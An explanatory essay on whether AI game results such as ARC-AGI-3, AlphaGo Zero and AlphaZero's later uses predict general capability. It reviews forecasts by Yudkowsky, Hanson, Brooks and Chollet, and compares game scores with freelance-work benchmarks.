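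This exchange makes special training seem likely but doesn't prove it, and it implies that some of the improvement was general. Ning compares the situation to early tests of programming, where models first did well on a few famous benchmarks and later became useful for a much wider range of work as developers trained them on more cases. If game training has the same result, preparing for a test will have given models a broader ability.

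Training on similar games would also not be enough by itself. According to ARC Prize's results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% in late September, and its smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% nine days later. Anthropic could have given both models the same practice games, so the difference suggests that a model needs considerable general ability to benefit from such practice, although the harnesses may have differed.

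Other critics object to how companies select their scores. TNW reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions until the number improves. An early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, its result with maximum reasoning, but the published version used a higher result. All six scores in the Provider Adapter were between 96.7% and 99.9%, so this choice made little difference, and far less than the choice of harness.

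### A winner that ran offline

In the prize competition, which uses the fully private games, entries run without an internet connection. This rules out commercial models such as Astra. Faisal reports that a company called Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

Tufa Labs had also won the competition's mid-year prize, with an entry called The Duck. It used a small open model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, which wrote and ran Python code to study each game. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-designed tools made The Duck play worse. The team credited its gains to better models and to showing the model a picture of the board as well as text. The third-placed entry at that stage also got its best score with its extra components switched off. Sutton's argument for general methods predicts results like these.

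Participants are allowed to build their entries specifically for ARC-AGI-3 and train them on any games, so the 72.56% may also reflect preparation. It does show that a system can learn most of these secret games without a model the size of Astra. The third-placed entrant said that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the secret ones, which is another reason for caution about the 99% and 95% that Zeng and colleagues reported.

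### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra met the efficiency requirement, but only for one kind of skill. The games are played on a small grid with a handful of actions, their rules always work the same way, and each level has a definite goal. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard in September.

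Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has spent years urging AI researchers to use symbolic models of the world, took Astra's shorthand as vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra's robustness the key question and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Some evidence supports that expectation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. All six fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, including two that score 98% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This work differs from the games in many ways, so the models may have failed for reasons other than an inability to learn. But the results do show that the ability to master a small unfamiliar game in a few dozen actions is not enough for an ordinary research job.

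ARC Prize's earlier benchmarks are another reason for caution. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model can nearly master one unfamiliar format and still do poorly on the next, even allowing for the harness. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than discovering existing rules.

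## Forecasts of general capability drawn from game results

In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities people use to play chess. Chollet recounts that Deep Blue disproved the assumption that a machine would need them too. People still make forecasts from game results, taking a win as a sign that powerful AI is close or a failure as a sign that it is far away. Several of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

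### AlphaGo Zero and the speed of progress

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and, after three days of self-play, was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence in his long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world.

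Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thought that a better basic design, or architecture, could produce very rapid gains. Hanson thought architecture mattered much less than accumulated knowledge and specialized components, which many companies would build and sell to one another. If Hanson was right, no laboratory could get far ahead of the others.

AlphaGo Zero seemed to fit Yudkowsky's view better. It used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and played better as a result. Its design was also simpler than AlphaGo's, with one network instead of two and no features chosen by people. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go, as a closed system, allows unlimited self-play.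 But people had needed centuries to learn the game, and even he had not expected progress to be this fast.

Hanson replied that computer science had for decades been producing simple, general tools, such as sorting methods and linear regression, that each beat people at many specific tasks. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, where the details matter more than the architecture. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

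The comparison between three days and several centuries mostly reflects the speed of computers. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A person playing ten games a day for fifty years would need about 27 lifetimes to play that many. But Go players throughout history have surely played many more games in total, so Yudkowsky's comparison with human tradition still has some merit.

Neither forecaster has been entirely right since. The forecast of centuries now looks far too long, and a single language model can do many kinds of work without a market of specialized components, as Yudkowsky's view suggested. But language models learned most of what they know from human writing, which AlphaGo Zero did without. No laboratory has left the others behind, either. With memory features, the best models of three companies score within three points of one another on ARC-AGI-3. The foom scenario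 remains untested because it concerns what happens once AI systems can improve themselves without much human help.

According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, evidence that would change Hanson's mind includes big, sudden innovations that greatly improve a system's performance, and important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates. He also suggests measuring progress in AI by tracking how many US jobs are automated. AlphaGo Zero was arguably a big, sudden innovation, but it affected only one game, and Hanson cares about effects across the economy.

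Yudkowsky drew a similar conclusion from EfficientZero, the program that learned Atari games from two hours of play. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to progress fairly smoothly. In a written conversation with him (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky wrote that the EfficientZero result, if true, refuted this view as applied to current AI. The jump was real, since EfficientZero's median score was almost five times MuZero's. But progress on the test then slowed, and the systems that mastered unfamiliar games in 2026 were language models. The sudden improvement was a poor guide to the pace of later progress, even on the same benchmark.

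### Performance and competence

A month before AlphaGo Zero appeared, Brooks (2017) warned against inferring too much from what a machine can do. When a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we rightly assume that they also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether one can eat it. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer any question about it. Brooks called this the difference between performance and competence.

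Broad words make it easier to mistake skill at a game for general capability. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, pointed out that "think" and "intelligence" each cover many different abilities, and the same is true of "play". Brooks wrote that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, while Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not. Later experiments with altered games largely support the claim about programs, but Brooks may have underestimated how much a rule change can hurt human experts, as one did in bridge.

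Brooks was right about the programs of the time, but some of his descriptions quickly became outdated. He wrote that machine learning needed a custom learning structure for each new kind of problem, and three months later AlphaZero learned three board games with one method. Current language models that accept images can answer his questions about frisbees. His warning against confusing performance with competence still applies to them, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) lists this confusion among the mistakes most relevant to predictions about today's AI.

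The warning also applies to failures. In another of Brooks's examples, a hardware store employee sends a customer who wants an electrical fitting to the garden tools. The customer reasonably concludes that the employee doesn't know the store, and asks someone else about bathroom fixtures. With machines, inferring general incompetence from one failure is as unsafe as inferring general competence from one success. Claude spent months in the last cave of Pokémon Red, but it mainly needed to see the floor switches, so the delay was not a sign of general incompetence.

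### From brittle agents to slow progress

Failures in games have also supported a broader forecast, which runs roughly as follows:

- Game agents lose much of their skill after small changes to a game.
- The real world is full of changes that nobody planned for.
- Therefore the methods that produced these agents will not lead to general AI, and progress towards it will be slow.

Both premises are broadly true. Game agents often did much worse when a game was changed, though there were exceptions, such as IMPALA, which still won at Pong when its opponent stood still. On the premise about the real world, Chollet cites research in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive by imitating examples.

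But this argument draws a conclusion about training methods from premises about trained agents. An agent may be useless after a small change even though its training method works on a wide range of problems. For example, a BBF network that has learned Pong cannot play Breakout at all, yet the BBF method learned 29 Atari games that its developers had not tuned it on. To predict whether a method will become general, one has to look at how many problems it can learn and how much help it needs with each.

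A defender of the argument can reply that if engineers have to adapt and retrain a system whenever something changes, the engineers are doing the generalizing. This reply is fair, and it makes the forecast testable, because one can check what people had to do each time they applied a game-playing method to something else.

The argument also assumes that today's methods will stay in use, but another method might produce a general system even if self-play never did. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, based its forecast partly on AI systems' low scores on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3. The essay treats the test as a low bar and mentions the hope that systems might clear it within a few years. They cleared it by 2026, when the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91%, up from 24% in 2025, according to Faisal. The forecast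 may still come true, but low scores on these puzzles no longer support it.

### AlphaZero's method outside games

In 2019 Chollet wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. DeepMind has since built several systems that use AlphaZero's main idea, in which a neural network guides a search and learns from the results of its own attempts. To use it, the researchers turned each new problem into a kind of single-player game:

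| System | What counts as a move | How the computer checks the result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Choosing one multiplication in a method for multiplying matrices | The moves must add up exactly to the required calculation | The game, a new network design, and practice problems with known solutions |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Adding one instruction to a short program | Tests of whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs | The game, a network that reads programs, and the tests |
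| AlphaProof (2024) | Adding a step to a mathematical proof | The proof checker Lean | A language model to start from, example proofs, and a way to translate millions of problems into Lean's language |

AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, using fewer multiplications. The ordinary method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, though it works only in a form of arithmetic where all numbers are 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. One trained network handled matrices of many sizes.

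AlphaDev discovered slightly shorter routines for sorting a few items, and engineers added them to a widely used C++ library. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems by hand into the formal language Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants have nine hours for all six.

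Chollet's remark was therefore out of date within three years. None of these systems used a network that had learned chess or Go, so no skill at those games carried over, but the training method did. The argument from brittleness does not allow for this kind of transfer.

The amount of human work still gives the argument some support. For each system, a team of researchers had to find a suitable way to state the problem and, usually, a new kind of network. The method has also spread only to problems where, as in chess, a computer can work out the exact effect of each move and check the final result automatically. Running a school or repairing a boiler is much harder to put in that form.

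AlphaProof did some of its own retraining, which people would otherwise have had to organize. When it could not solve one of the hardest problems, it generated many variations and practised on them to prepare for another attempt at the original. Chollet could still object that it learned through a great deal of practice, but a forecast that such systems would always depend on engineers to retrain them would have been wrong about AlphaProof.

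### How Chollet's forecasts changed

In 2019, Chollet thought that deep learning models worked much like his lookup table, and that high scores at games brought general AI no closer. But his view was more careful than the argument from brittleness, because he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might generalize much better. To show this, he wrote, researchers would have to measure generalization directly instead of beating people at another video game.

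By June 2024 language models had become far more capable, but they still did badly at François Chollet's original ARC puzzles. Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet on his podcast why the best language model should not master the test within a year. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* reports Chollet's answer that only experiments could settle the question, though he doubted that larger language models would be enough and thought existing methods had reached a plateau. That year he also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated this remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* in October 2026, when it no longer reflected the latest results.

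In December 2024, within the year Patel had allowed, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the secret ARC puzzles within the competition's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a post for ARC Prize, Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but said o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, perhaps a little like AlphaZero searches through moves.

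Whether o3 proved Chollet wrong depends on what counts as making a model larger. He had doubted that a model could solve the puzzles just by learning from more text, and much of o3's success came from reasoning at length about each puzzle. A critic could reply that o3 was still the same kind of model and just used more computation. Chollet was right that developers would have to change their methods, but they did so sooner than he expected.

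Chollet then lowered his estimate of what the puzzles had measured. In a January 2025 post reproduced by Willison (2025), he described the first ARC as the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, in which failing meant that a system had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar problems and passing meant that it had at least some. He had already acknowledged in 2019 that the test had weaknesses and would need refinement, so this may be less of a change in standards than it sounds.

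Chollet continued to distinguish larger models from models that adapt. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the era of simply scaling up models was over and that the field was moving towards systems that work out solutions to new problems. In a talk announced in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he argued that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, had plateaued on true generalization.

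In February 2026, shortly before the release of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet predicted that AI systems would master it in about a year, or sooner if large companies targeted it. GPT-6 Astra did so six months after the benchmark's release. Another user in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex quoted Chollet's response that progress had been about twice as fast as he had anticipated and would surprise many people.

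This was a fairly good forecast. He expected rapid progress at a time when every leading model scored below 1%, and he named in advance the main reason it might come sooner. His earlier mistake was to rely on what language models could do at the time. He gave no date for AGI in any of these statements, so they can't be used to judge whether he has become better at predicting that.

### What game scores predict now

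After Astra's result, some people concluded that AGI had arrived. The consultancy Forrester had forecast a first stage of AGI for some time between 2026 and 2030, and its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* cites the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores as a sign that this stage has begun. Forrester's definition of the stage requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision, on connected tasks that take days. This is a modest standard for something called general, and short puzzle games are poor evidence that a system meets even this standard. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

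OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, so a test of such work would be more relevant to its claim. Its benchmark for this is GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra.

The Remote Labor Index provides a useful comparison. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects for which clients had paid people. It counts how often an agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% at first. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Their results at games look quite different:

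| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, best official score | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7% | 81.2% |
| Chess rating on the Lichess scale | 1996 | 1867 |
| Remote Labor Index | About 21% | 41.3% |

Astra has the higher chess rating and the higher best score on ARC-AGI-3, but Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard. Only the standard harness ranks the models in the same order as the freelance work. This could be because that harness requires models to decide for themselves what to write down, which is also useful on a long project. But with only two models, any test has an even chance of matching the order by luck.

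Astra's game score would also have been a poor forecast of its success at paid work. It scored 99.9% on the games, almost five times its success rate on freelance projects. Still, scores on both tests rose greatly within about a year, so the models that mastered unfamiliar games were also much better at paid work than earlier models. Better game scores may be a sign of general improvement, even when they are a poor measure of its size.

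One likely reason for the difference is that games are easy to score. Every level of ARC-AGI-3 and every game of chess has a definite end. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer, and on open-ended ones. Marcus likewise expected Astra to do best in verifiable domains. Developers can train a model on millions of verifiable tasks without a person judging each attempt. If this explanation is right, game scores should be a better guide to mathematics and to programming with automatic tests than to design or management.

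The rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows that AI is quickly getting better at open-ended work too, so the gap does not mean that such work is out of reach. Even a model that could do the work might change the economy slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of change to depend more on how people and organizations adapt than on what AI can do.

Few studies have measured how closely game scores correlate with other abilities. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared 13 leading language models on several video games and on other benchmarks, and found that each game drew on a different mix of abilities, which suggests that no single game can stand in for the others. It also found that a model trained on one game by reinforcement learning improved at games it had not practised and at some planning tasks outside games. This is direct evidence that practising a game can build a somewhat broader skill,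 although planning tasks are among the tasks most similar to games.

In 2019 Chollet wanted AI researchers to adopt a rule from intelligence testing, that test makers should state what a test predicts and, ideally, measure how well it does so. For ARC-AGI-3, this would mean comparing many models released at about the same time, since newer models tend to do better at nearly everything. Researchers could then check whether adding game scores to mathematics and programming scores gives a better prediction of how well models do freelance work. ARC-AGI-3 may no longer suit such a study, because the best models all score close to 100% with memory features. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves, which would be closer to what Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about.
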